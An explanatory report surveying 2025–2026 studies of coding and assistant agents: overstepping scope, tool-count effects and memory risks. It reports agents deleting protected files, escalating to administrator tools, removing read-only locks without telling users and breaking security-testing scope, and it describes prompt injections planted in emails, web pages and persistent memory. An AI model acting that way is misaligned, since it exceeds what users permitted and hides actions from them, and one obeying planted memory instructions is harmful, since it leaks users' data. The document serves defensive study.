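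In the larger set, 11.8% is a high rate for runs in which the agent was told explicitly what was out of scope. In one such run, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted a folder containing a file marked "do not delete". The absolute rates are probably somewhat inflated, though, because people who reviewed a sample of 50 runs rejected 6 of the 25 that the rules had flagged.

### Products that ask before continuing

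In the same study, Qu and colleagues compared four products running the same three models. They describe OpenHands as asking before it continues and the other three products as permissive by default.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
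| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

On these figures, OpenHands overstepped far less than its competitors and finished slightly more of its tasks. The set-up gives little support to the idea that asking for permission keeps an agent in bounds, because the researchers had switched off interactive confirmation in the products so that the runs could proceed unattended. No person approved or refused anything, so the difference must come from something else in the way each harness instructs and runs the model.

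A follow-up by some of the same researchers reversed the ranking. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 10,000 runs with the same four products and five models, and found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of runs. OpenHands now had the highest average rate, at 36.16%, compared with 16.08% for Codex, 14.60% for Claude Code and 11.20% for Gemini CLI. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate for OpenHands rose from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8%.

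The follow-up changed the definition to also include any run in which the agent added or deleted a file without being asked. This rule did not distinguish unwanted files from ones the user would have been happy to have, so a product that leaves working files behind would score badly even if it did little harm. The follow-up also focused on the scenarios that most often caused trouble and added text that nudged the agent to overreach. Qu and colleagues therefore say that their figures measure how often they could elicit the behaviour, not how often users would encounter it.

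There is no good evidence yet that products that ask before acting overstep less. In both studies, though, overstepping depended heavily on the product the model ran in. In the follow-up, the choice of product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates, the choice of model for 21%, and the pairing of the two for the rest. One model, GLM-5, overstepped in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenHands. A model's reputation for staying in scope is therefore a poor guide to how a given product built on it will behave.

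### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent can also overreach with tools it is allowed to use. To check one calendar entry, an assistant might call the calendar tool or a tool that searches the user's whole workspace, including email and files. Either will find the entry, but the second exposes far more data if something goes wrong.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures this choice. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers. Any one of the six can complete the task. Two AI models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which an ordinary tool fell short. An agent therefore has no need for a stronger tool while there is an ordinary one it hasn't tried.

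The benchmark makes each ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it. The tool works on the next call. The stronger tools work the first time. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student who has met the course requirements. The small model Qwen3-4B tried the ordinary enrolment tool and got a message that the service was briefly unavailable and that it should retry. It switched instead to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

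Yang and colleagues tested eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a stronger tool unnecessarily in under 10% of scenarios. Six of the eleven did so in more than 30%, including the small open model Qwen3-8B at 64.9%. Models were most likely to pick tools that gave them an administrator's authority or skipped a safety check, and least likely to pick tools that affected more people or systems than the task required.

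Even the careful models were more likely to use a stronger tool after ordinary tools had failed. Out of 544 scenarios, GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in 5, turned to one after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and did so after trying two in 35. The rate rose more steeply than these counts, because fewer scenarios were still open at each stage. It was 0.9% at the first stage and at least 6.7% at the last, since at most 526 scenarios could have got that far without GPT-5.2 already having used a stronger tool.

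Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors reduce a model's confidence in the weaker tools. The explanation may also be simpler, because the benchmark's standard prompt told the agent that it could try other tools when one failed and did not discourage using the stronger ones. The test measures what agents do by default, when nobody has stated a limit on privilege.

### When a limit looks like an obstacle

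A new restriction often looks to an agent like a tool that has stopped working. If a broader tool is still available, the agent may switch to it, leaving the user more exposed than before the restriction.

ToolPrivBench does not show this directly, because its errors were connection faults, not refusals. Lim and Neo (2026) come closer in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one off partway through, and had an AI model play the user and the computer from that point on. In one test, the agent had to change a particular file, and the simulated computer reported that the file was read-only.

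Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, most often by changing the file's permissions. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro copied the contents into a new file and deleted the original. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra found a second lock on the file, removed it too, and never mentioned it to the user.

A read-only mark blocks edits, but the agent's account has the authority to remove the mark, so the limit holds only if the agent chooses to leave it alone. In practice that makes it a stated limit, and because it comes with no explanation, an agent could reasonably take it for a fault that needs repair.

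Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change the files' permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the refusal alone had not stopped, never got round the protection once the rule was added. Kimi K3 still got round it in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for ways past it.

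The other set-ups produced lower rates. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. This probably understates how often the models would use a login they found, because in some runs the agent never came across the file. When the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, the models edited files anyway in 6 to 31 runs. Some of those edits changed only comments or notes, and a human reviewer would have allowed them.

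These are simulations, and the model that played the user and judged the results came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the agent in Anthropic's log behaved similarly when it hit a login error and started looking for other tokens. Narrowing the email assistant's login therefore achieves little while a broader token is still on the machine, as one was at PocketOS. Removing the broad access first is safer. Developers should also label deliberate refusals as deliberate in the error message or the project's instructions, since the agent may otherwise treat them as errors to fix.

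### Prompting and training as remedies

Yang and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, which was to add a rule to the prompt. It told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before moving up. The rule reduced unnecessary use of stronger tools, but it helped less once the ordinary tools began to fail, which is when the agent most needed it.

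They also tested whether general safety training makes agents less likely to use stronger tools than they need, and found that it mostly did not. A published method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut the harmfulness score of the model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7% on a standard test, but the model's unnecessary use of stronger tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. In a second model, Ministral-8B, unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%.

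Training aimed at the behaviour worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models on about 2,000 worked examples in which an agent compares the tools' powers and keeps using the weaker ones. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its own attempts. An agent earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 for turning to a stronger tool after trying every ordinary one, but lost 1 point if it turned to a stronger tool sooner.

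Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary escalation fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The lowest rate was 18.9%, for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it acts. Scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and tool selection stayed within about 4% of their former level.

However, the training scenarios closely resembled the test. In both, an ordinary tool failed once and then worked, so the models may partly have learned that retrying works. Even the best of the trained models escalated about twice as often as GPT-5.2 did without this training. Model developers can improve this behaviour, but a company that only uses the models has to rely on prompts or on removing the stronger tools.

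### Tasks that cannot be finished inside the limit

In all of these tests the agent had some acceptable way to proceed. The benchmark *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) instead gives agents 30 authorised security-testing tasks with a written scope, and they can reach the stated goal only by going outside that scope. The right response is to stop and report that the goal can't be reached within the scope.

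Caldwell and colleagues found that eight models stayed within their stated scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. They counted 558 violations across all 1,440 runs with a stated scope. They could prove 227 of these mechanically, because the agent handed in a result it could not have obtained legitimately. An AI judge identified the other 331 from the record of the agent's actions. The judge tended to be too strict, and an expert who checked 50 of its findings agreed with 36. Correcting for this raises the range to between 38.1% and 95.6%.

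A model's ability to complete the tasks did not predict how well it kept to the scope. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the tasks when no scope applied and kept to the scope in 70.0% of runs when one did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.1% and 34.4%. Trinity Large Thinking kept to the scope most often but completed only 12.2% of the tasks without one, so it may have stayed within the scope partly because it could not get near the boundary.

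Caldwell and colleagues also wrote each scope both as a casual message and as a formal brief with numbered rules of engagement. Overall, agents kept to the formal version no better than the casual one. They advise stating the scope clearly but not relying on its wording in place of technical barriers and monitoring.

Every task forces a choice between the goal and the limit, so they regard the violation rates as an upper bound for work that can be done within the limit. Lim and Neo's result fits that reading, since a written rule stopped two models completely in their study, and an agent that obeyed it could often put the new code in a different file. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison only suggests that stated limits are weakest when an agent can't do the job without breaking them. A user can rarely tell in advance which jobs those will be, so it is safer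 to deny the agent access to any action that nobody can undo.

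## Does a smaller set of tools or a shorter context make an AI system work better?

Older and cheaper models tend to work better with short tool lists, but surplus tools hardly affect the best models of 2026. Many engineers expect that removing the email assistant's delete tool for safety will also make the assistant work better, because the tool's description is no longer in the text the model reads at every step. The model then has fewer options and less to read before the user's request. However, an agent that lacks one tool it needs may fail the whole task.

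### How surplus tools get in the way

The tool descriptions in a model's context can be long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before the agent had received any requests.

The harness sends the whole list again on every pass through the agent loop. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, worked out what this costs for a list of just over 300 tools, which takes about 30,000 tokens. A task with 11 tool calls needs 12 passes, so the model reads about 360,000 tokens of tool descriptions. By comparison, it writes about 900 tokens of its own and gets about 1,750 back from the tools. Some providers charge less for text that repeats. If the 11 repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the list costs as much as 63,000 tokens at the full rate:

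*30,000 + 11 × 30,000 × 0.1 = 63,000*

Long tool lists also slow agents down. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured the delay on a gateway that Alibaba Cloud built to connect agents to its own services. An agent running Qwen3-Plus took 55.7 seconds on average to issue a tool call when it was shown 372 tools, and 6.2 seconds when the gateway showed it only the 15 best matches. Token use fell from about 506,000 to 21,000.

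A long list of tools also gives the model more chances to choose badly. According to Anthropic's guidance, agents most often fail by picking the wrong tool or filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names. A tool can suit the task but not the current step. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email and draft a reply. Tools for searching, reading, drafting, sending and archiving all relate to that request, but only the search tool is useful until the agent knows which message the user means.

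A single unnecessary tool can lead a model to treat its task as narrower than it is. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, first with no tool and then with a tool from the same subject that could not answer the question. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Without tools, it identified an anemometer, but with a weather lookup tool attached, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

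Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing in the same test. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope brought Flash-Lite back up to 64.4%, but it also made some of the models less likely to use the tool when they needed it. None of the six models is newer than 2025.

### What happened when developers shortened the list

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used to give the model about 40 built-in tools in the VS Code editor. *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* describes cutting the default list to 13. When GitHub tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on benchmarks of real programming work, the shorter list raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 5 percentage points. In a trial with live users, the average response finished 400 milliseconds sooner. GitHub says that with the full list, the agent ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called ones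 it did not need.

GitHub was testing its own product and gives no margin of error for the gain. It also kept the other 27 tools available, sorted into four groups, such as web tools and testing tools, that the model can open when it needs them. The change may have improved Copilot's focus, but it didn't limit what the agent could do.

Academic tests found larger effects, mostly with weaker models. Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanMCP*, built a set of requests for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. They gave three models 500 requests, each with one correct tool among others.

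| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

All three models lost about ten points when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. They are small, cheap models from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current flagship models. AI models wrote the requests, which are tidier than what people type.

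Li, Song and colleagues saw a similar decline in a newer model. On a public benchmark, Qwen3.6-Plus picked the right tool 92.4% of the time when it had 15 to choose from and 78.2% when it had 640. In a separate test with cloud tools, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew.

### Response limits and stronger models

A model that calls no tool may in many cases have been cut off by the harness rather than overwhelmed by the choice. In October 2026, *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 combinations of model and provider. It kept each office task the same and varied the number of visible tools from 8 to 128. The added tools were near copies of the right ones, but for a different workspace, region or collection, and the prompt explained how to tell them apart.

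With the longer list of tools, success fell by 12.3 points on average. But the harness ended any response longer than 1,024 tokens, and for many of the models the limit applied to their private reasoning too. When models were shown 128 tools, the harness cut off 411 runs, 391 of them before the model had called any tool. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six combinations it had affected most, the loss from the longer list shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7.

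A developer who saw only the first result would have blamed the number of tools and deleted some, even though a higher response limit would have recovered nearly all the lost work.

Results also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the main test, the harness narrowed the list to the right tools after the model's first correct call, which was possible only because the harness had the answer key. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which all the tools stayed visible, as they would in most products.

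| Model | Change in success, list narrows (points) | Change in success, full list stays (points) | Runs cut off with 128 tools, list narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −2.1 | −11.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.8 | −16.7 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |
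| GLM-5.3 | −53.5 | −59.7 | 56.2% |

Adding 120 surplus tools made almost no difference to the success rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Two of OpenAI's cheaper models still performed adequately when the tool list narrowed, but their success rates fell by more than ten points when it didn't. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate fell by about 18 points even though the response limit cut off hardly any of its runs, so the limit can't explain every loss. The tasks are synthetic and most conditions were run only once per model, so small differences are unreliable.

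Li, Yang and colleagues found the same difference between older and newer models. They added irrelevant tools in stages until the list held more than 300. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed noticeably less work. GitHub's gain of 2 to 5 points may therefore be smaller with the models that Copilot users choose today, though GitHub has not published a test with those models.

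One result suggests that recent models can still benefit from a short list of tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes a small program that decides how many tools to show the model for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the program set the number, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five. The difference was larger, 76.8% compared with 60.9%, on requests where the list included the right tool but did not rank it first.

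### When the filter hides a tool the task needs

A company with thousands of tools cannot show them all to a model, because the descriptions would not fit in the model's context. The usual solution is *tool retrieval*, in which software searches the full list and shows the model only the best matches for a request. Most retrieval software compares the wording or meaning of the request with that of each tool's description.

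Using a search to choose which tools a model sees helps only if the search finds the right ones. Laddha and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with 2,000 tools, and it chose correctly 65% of the time when it was shown all of them. With the best of three filters, which passed on ten tools per request, its accuracy rose to 76%. With the worst, it fell to 59%, because that filter included the right tool in only 61% of its lists.

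Each request in that test needed a single tool. ComplexMCP, which Li, Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, uses tasks in which many tools depend on one another. It has over 300 tools, about half of which belong to seven simulated applications, including a chat service, a shop and a stock-trading app. The hardest of its 47 handwritten tasks need more than 30 different tools. Software compares the final state of the applications with the correct one. A task counts as a success only if the agent made every required change and no others.

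The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash with the full list of tools, with only the 30 or 60 that a filter ranked as most relevant, and with a search tool that let the agent look up other tools as it worked.

| Tools available to Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks succeeded | Required changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| All (over 300) | 55.3% | 85.8% |
| 30 most relevant | 13.5% | 22.2% |
| 60 most relevant | 27.7% | 42.0% |
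| Found by the agent's own searches | 36.9% | 70.9% |

Claude Opus 4 followed the same pattern, succeeding on 41.8% of tasks with the full list of tools and 11.3% when the list was filtered to 30. Three human volunteers, who had every tool and one attempt per task, succeeded on 93.6%.

The filter failed because a necessary tool may not resemble the request. In the chat application, sending a message may first require the agent to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's ID, lift a block on the contact and obtain an extra privilege. A request to message a friend resembles the description of the "send message" tool but not that of a network tool, so the filter leaves the network tool out. The agent then tries to send the message and gets an error. With 30 tools, Gemini 3 Flash made 6.45 failed calls per task, up from 0.68 with the full list.

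The filter in ComplexMCP used the same small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, as the best filter in HumanMCP. Filtering with this model helped when each request needed one tool but seriously hurt performance when tools depended on one another, although the tests also differed in size and in the agents used.

Li, Song and colleagues found the same weakness when searching commercial cloud tools. To create a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, a customer must usually create a private network and a virtual switch first. Search by meaning found every prerequisite tool for only 29.1% of queries when there were 394 tools to search, and for 24.5% when there were 3,616. Letting the model search again for missing tools raised these figures to 73.3% and 56.1%. When the software worked out the dependencies between tools in advance and added the prerequisites automatically, the figure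 was 100% for both sets. These figures measure how often the agent received the right tools and don't show whether it finished the job.

Babu and Iyer's filter also uses dependencies. It looks for a route to the goal much as their Risk-Aware Causal Gating does, but it picks the shortest one and shows the model only the next tool on it. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, the agent first gets the tool that searches the calendar, and gets the tool that changes an event only after it has found the event's ID. In 102 simulated tasks, the filter reduced the visible tools from 100 to one per step and cut token use by about 90%. Its success rate matched that of the best of the other dependency-based filters, but it relies on somebody describing every tool correctly.

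These differences probably also explain why PRISM could remove most of an agent's tools with so little loss in performance, because it selected tools by their effect on the outcome rather than by how relevant they sounded. A team that hasn't tested its tools this way or mapped their dependencies may do better to show a strong model the full list, as long as the team controls the dangerous tools in some other way.

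The ComplexMCP comparison covers only 47 tasks and two models from 2025, and its filter was small and simple. A better filter would probably have lost less.

### Fewer unwanted changes, but less work

ComplexMCP also counts unwanted changes, such as an extra item in a shopping order. Gemini 3 Flash made 4.39 unwanted changes for every 100 required ones with every tool available, and 2.82 with 30 tools, a reduction of more than a third. On this measure alone, the filter appears to have made the agent safer.

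But the agent was also doing far less. It completed 85.8% of the required changes with the full list and 22.2% with 30 tools. Dividing the unwanted changes by the completed ones gives a measure of damage per unit of useful work:

- all tools: 4.39 ÷ 85.8 ≈ 0.05
- 30 tools: 2.82 ÷ 22.2 ≈ 0.13
- 60 tools: 2.97 ÷ 42.0 ≈ 0.07
- the agent's own searches: 5.93 ÷ 70.9 ≈ 0.08

The agent with 30 tools made about two and a half times as many unwanted changes for each change it got right. It made fewer unwanted changes in total because it did less work.

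These ratios are rough because they divide one average by another. The increase is also specific to Gemini 3 Flash. For Claude Opus 4, the ratio was practically unchanged, at 0.098 with all tools and 0.104 with 30. Limiting the list to 30 tools did not make the agent more careful with either model.

The lower total is a real reduction in harm if the user drops the unfinished work. But if the user reruns the agent until the work is done, the damage per completed change is a better guide to the total harm. Filters that withhold specific dangerous tools may do better on both measures, since this one chose tools by relevance and ignored risk.

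### Fewer tools with more authority

A shorter list of tools can even give an agent more power. The cloud company Vercel has an internal agent called d0 that answers employees' questions about business data by writing database queries. Andrew Qu's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* (Vercel, December 2025) describes replacing most of d0's tools with a shell. The published code lists 17 tools before the change, for jobs such as looking up table names, checking the syntax of a query and formatting results. Afterwards it lists two, one that runs any shell command and one that runs a database query.

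| | 17 tools | Shell and query tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

Vercel reports that success rose from 80% to 100% with the shorter list of tools, but it used only five test questions, so the new agent got just one more right. Vercel also reports that the old agent averaged about 12 steps, but its worst run took 100, so its average over five questions must have been at least 20. Vercel rewrote the instructions and changed how the agent gets its background information at the same time, so the results don't show how much the shorter list contributed.

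The test is more useful as an example of how an agent can gain authority while losing tools. A tool that checks syntax can do far less harm than a shell. Vercel ran the shell in a sandbox, a product it sells, and copied in only the documentation files the agent needed, so a bad command would damage only copies. But the article doesn't mention whether the sandbox blocks outgoing connections. If the sandbox allows them, an attacker who tricked the agent could have it query the database with its other tool and send the results out through the shell.

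GitHub similarly included terminal access in Copilot's 13 core tools and put narrower tools for notebooks and testing into groups that the model must open first. A developer who wants the shortest list that still covers most tasks will favour general tools, because each replaces several narrow ones, but following least privilege means choosing narrow ones. The email assistant could have one tool that runs any command on the mailbox, or separate tools for searching, reading, drafting and replying within a thread. The separate tools take up more context but are safer.

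### Too much context and too little

Documents, earlier messages and tool results also take up context, and too much of this material can make a model less accurate. *The 99% Success Paradox* reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points when a search returned 100 items to the model, even though the right material was nearly always among them.

Tools can add to the problem by producing more text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) compared two ways of having a model edit documents over a long series of tasks. In one, the model wrote out each edited file in full. In the other, it had tools to read files, write them and run code, which should have allowed small, precise edits. All four models did worse with the tools, which added an average of 6% to the damage by the end. With tools, the models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and read two to five times as much text as they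 did without them. The extra text is one likely cause, but the tools also changed how the models worked, and the harness was basic.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a similar effect on problems that models could solve unaided. The models still called a tool about once per problem on average, and Gemini 3 scored 11.49% lower with tools than without.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that recent models can handle a moderate build-up of context. Average success did not measurably change when a task required six records instead of two. In another test, the agent had to follow a chain of records, each pointing to the next. The success rate was 91.2% when the chain took two calls, 85.0% when it took 14, and zero when it took 30. Most of the 30-call runs reached their limit of 128,000 total tokens, which counted the growing context again on every pass. The drop to zero therefore reflects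 the token limit more than the models' ability to handle long text.

Too little context causes a different kind of error. Suppose a client writes "go ahead on the terms we discussed", and the user copies only that message into the paste-only assistant, but the terms are in an earlier email. The assistant can ask for them, write something vague or guess, and a guess may commit the user to the wrong price. A more capable model would not solve this, because the message does not contain the price.

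Li, Song and colleagues measured a case of this kind, in which some of Alibaba Cloud's users typed only an identifier, such as the ID of a server, and expected the system to work out what they wanted. The search for suitable tools included the right one 80.8% of the time. Having an AI model rewrite the request first raised this only to 82.4%, because the model couldn't tell what kind of object the ID referred to. The engineers then gave the model a small amount of background, a set of rules that matched patterns in the IDs to types of object, and the figure rose to 99.5%.

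For d0, Vercel's engineers had also written code to select the "relevant" parts of the database's documentation for each question, because they expected the model to get lost in the rest. They came to believe that this selection was holding the model back, so the new agent reads the files directly. Vercel says this worked only because the files were already clear and consistently named. The test had only five questions, so it is weak evidence about context as well as about tools.

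An agent that looks things up as it works seems able to keep its context short with nothing out of reach, which avoids both problems, but it has to realise when something is missing. The read-only email assistant works this way when it searches for the earlier message about terms. In ComplexMCP, however, agents often assumed that an application was in its default, empty state. In one task, a shopping basket already held a banana from an earlier session. The agent could have checked the basket with a single call, but it just added the new items and bought everything, including the banana.

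The same difficulty may explain why Gemini 3 Flash did worse when it had to search for tools than when it could see them all, since an agent is unlikely to search for a network tool if nothing in its context suggests that it needs one. A short note in the context can suggest this. For the email assistant, the note could be a standing instruction to read the earlier messages in a thread before replying about prices, which takes far fewer tokens than loading the whole mailbox.

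## What does switching off memory protect against, and what does it cost?

Switching off memory keeps a planted instruction, a private detail or a record of the user's opinions from carrying over into later sessions. It does not protect the session in which the assistant first reads a hostile email or learns the private detail. The user also has to supply the same background every time. For example, the user must remind an email assistant in each session to read the earlier messages in a thread before it replies about prices.

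### How products remember

Software gives an AI system memory by saving information from one session, organising it, and putting some of it into the context of a later session. The model itself does not change between sessions. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), chat assistants increasingly store the saved information as ordinary text and insert it ahead of the user's request.

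The stored text has several sources. ChatGPT's memory began with "saved memories", individual notes such as a dietary preference. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains. Agents can also write notes for themselves. GitHub's coding agents record facts about a repository, such as how its developers name log files, and cite the code that supports each one.

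A limit on memory can apply at any of four steps. The examples in this table come from OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* and GitHub's documentation for Copilot.

| Step | What the software does | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Saves something from the session | A temporary ChatGPT conversation creates no memories |
| Storing | Keeps, merges or rewrites entries | Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days |
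| Retrieving | Adds entries to a new context | Conversations in a ChatGPT project with its own memory cannot draw on those outside it |
| Deleting | Removes entries | The user deletes a saved memory and the conversation it came from |

Turning memory off may stop only some of these steps. Turning off Memory in ChatGPT leaves past conversations in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the conversation. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

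### Planted instructions that outlast the session

A prompt injection can have a longer effect if the software saves it to memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent that believes the email may leak one invoice if it has no memory, but if it has memory, it may apply the false preference to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

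The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, measured this by joining office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into sequences of sessions. They planted one instruction in one tool result in the first session and did not interfere again. They tested an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, with each of five open-source memory systems.

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted text | Sequences in which the agent later obeyed it | Sequences, with text tuned to the system |
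|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the systems saved some form of the instruction almost every time. Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, saved it in 61% of runs. The systems differed more in what they retrieved. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned only facts about relationships.

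With Letta, the agent obeyed the instruction in 16.7% of sequences and in 15.3% of all later sessions. Because the two figures are so close, the agent probably obeyed in nearly every later session of the sequences where it obeyed at all. Letta keeps a core part of its memory in context from one session to the next, which would explain this.

Planted text can also spread, because when an agent obeys the instruction, the software may save a record of that session as a new memory entry. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted text got at least some of it from these later entries, so deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction.

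A memory that already holds many entries offers some protection, because planted text has to compete with them. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory, then ran longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of task. The agent obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, it obeyed at least once in 45.2% of sequences.

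Switching memory off would have prevented all these later effects, because the instruction appeared only once. It would not have helped in the first session, where the agent obeyed the untuned instruction 21% to 25% of the time. And a real email stays in the mailbox, so an assistant without memory may read it again next week.

Researchers have also planted memories in commercial chat products, which do not use the five systems. In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reported that a website could make ChatGPT store memories chosen by an attacker. OpenAI closed a route for sending the user's data out, but websites could still plant memories. The Hacker News (2025) described researchers planting memories through a web page that the user had asked ChatGPT to summarise.

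### Why ChatGPT agent launched without memory

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run commands and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI disabled memory at launch to reduce the risk of attackers using prompt injections to steal data from memory. MemoryDojo instead tests what happens when attackers put instructions into memory.

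Three months earlier, ChatGPT had started drawing on all past conversations, which gave attackers more information to steal. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* explains that ChatGPT's software placed information from those conversations in the prompt. Anyone who wrote a web page or document that ChatGPT read could try to extract it.

In OpenAI's tests of the agent's visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in its context and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. The company tested the model without the product's other safeguards, so these figures overstate the risk to users. Disabling memory left less data in the context to steal, but an attacker could still target anything the user had connected to the agent.

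OpenAI said it might revisit its decision to switch off memory in ChatGPT agent. Since then it has expanded memory in ChatGPT generally, and the feature can now draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The help page on memory does not mention ChatGPT agent, so it is unclear whether the restriction still applies. The original reason for the restriction remains, since OpenAI still described prompt injection as an open challenge in a later post about its Atlas browser.

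### Private details in the wrong setting

Memory can cause harm even without an attacker if the assistant uses a stored detail where it does not belong. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases, each pairing a question with a set of memories, some of them from an unrelated part of the user's life. They generated three answers per case and counted a failure if an irrelevant memory clearly influenced any of them.

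The median failure rate was 53%, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Memories about education intruded most often on questions about health. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, failures fell to between one-twelfth and one-half of their former level, so the particular memories caused most of the failures.

These rates don't show how often users would see the problem, because an automated search selected cases that made models fail. The harm is also modest in most of the cases, since the user gets a distorted answer but no information reaches anyone else.

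The consequences are worse when the assistant writes to someone else. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that developers had trained further to be helpful, which then mentioned a family inheritance dispute in a visa application. A reply can also reveal a private fact through hints. *InferPriv* (2026) tested whether a curious recipient could work out sensitive facts about the user from an assistant's routine messages, and found that hints revealed considerably more than direct statements. Telling the model to protect privacy reduced both kinds of leak but did not eliminate the hints.

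A model's reply may leak information about a stored memory even when it contains no recognisable hint of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model random selections from a user's 15 stored memories and tried to identify them from its output. They did better than chance even for a memory that the output never discussed. A filter that searches outgoing mail for private details would miss this kind of leak, but withholding the memory prevents it.

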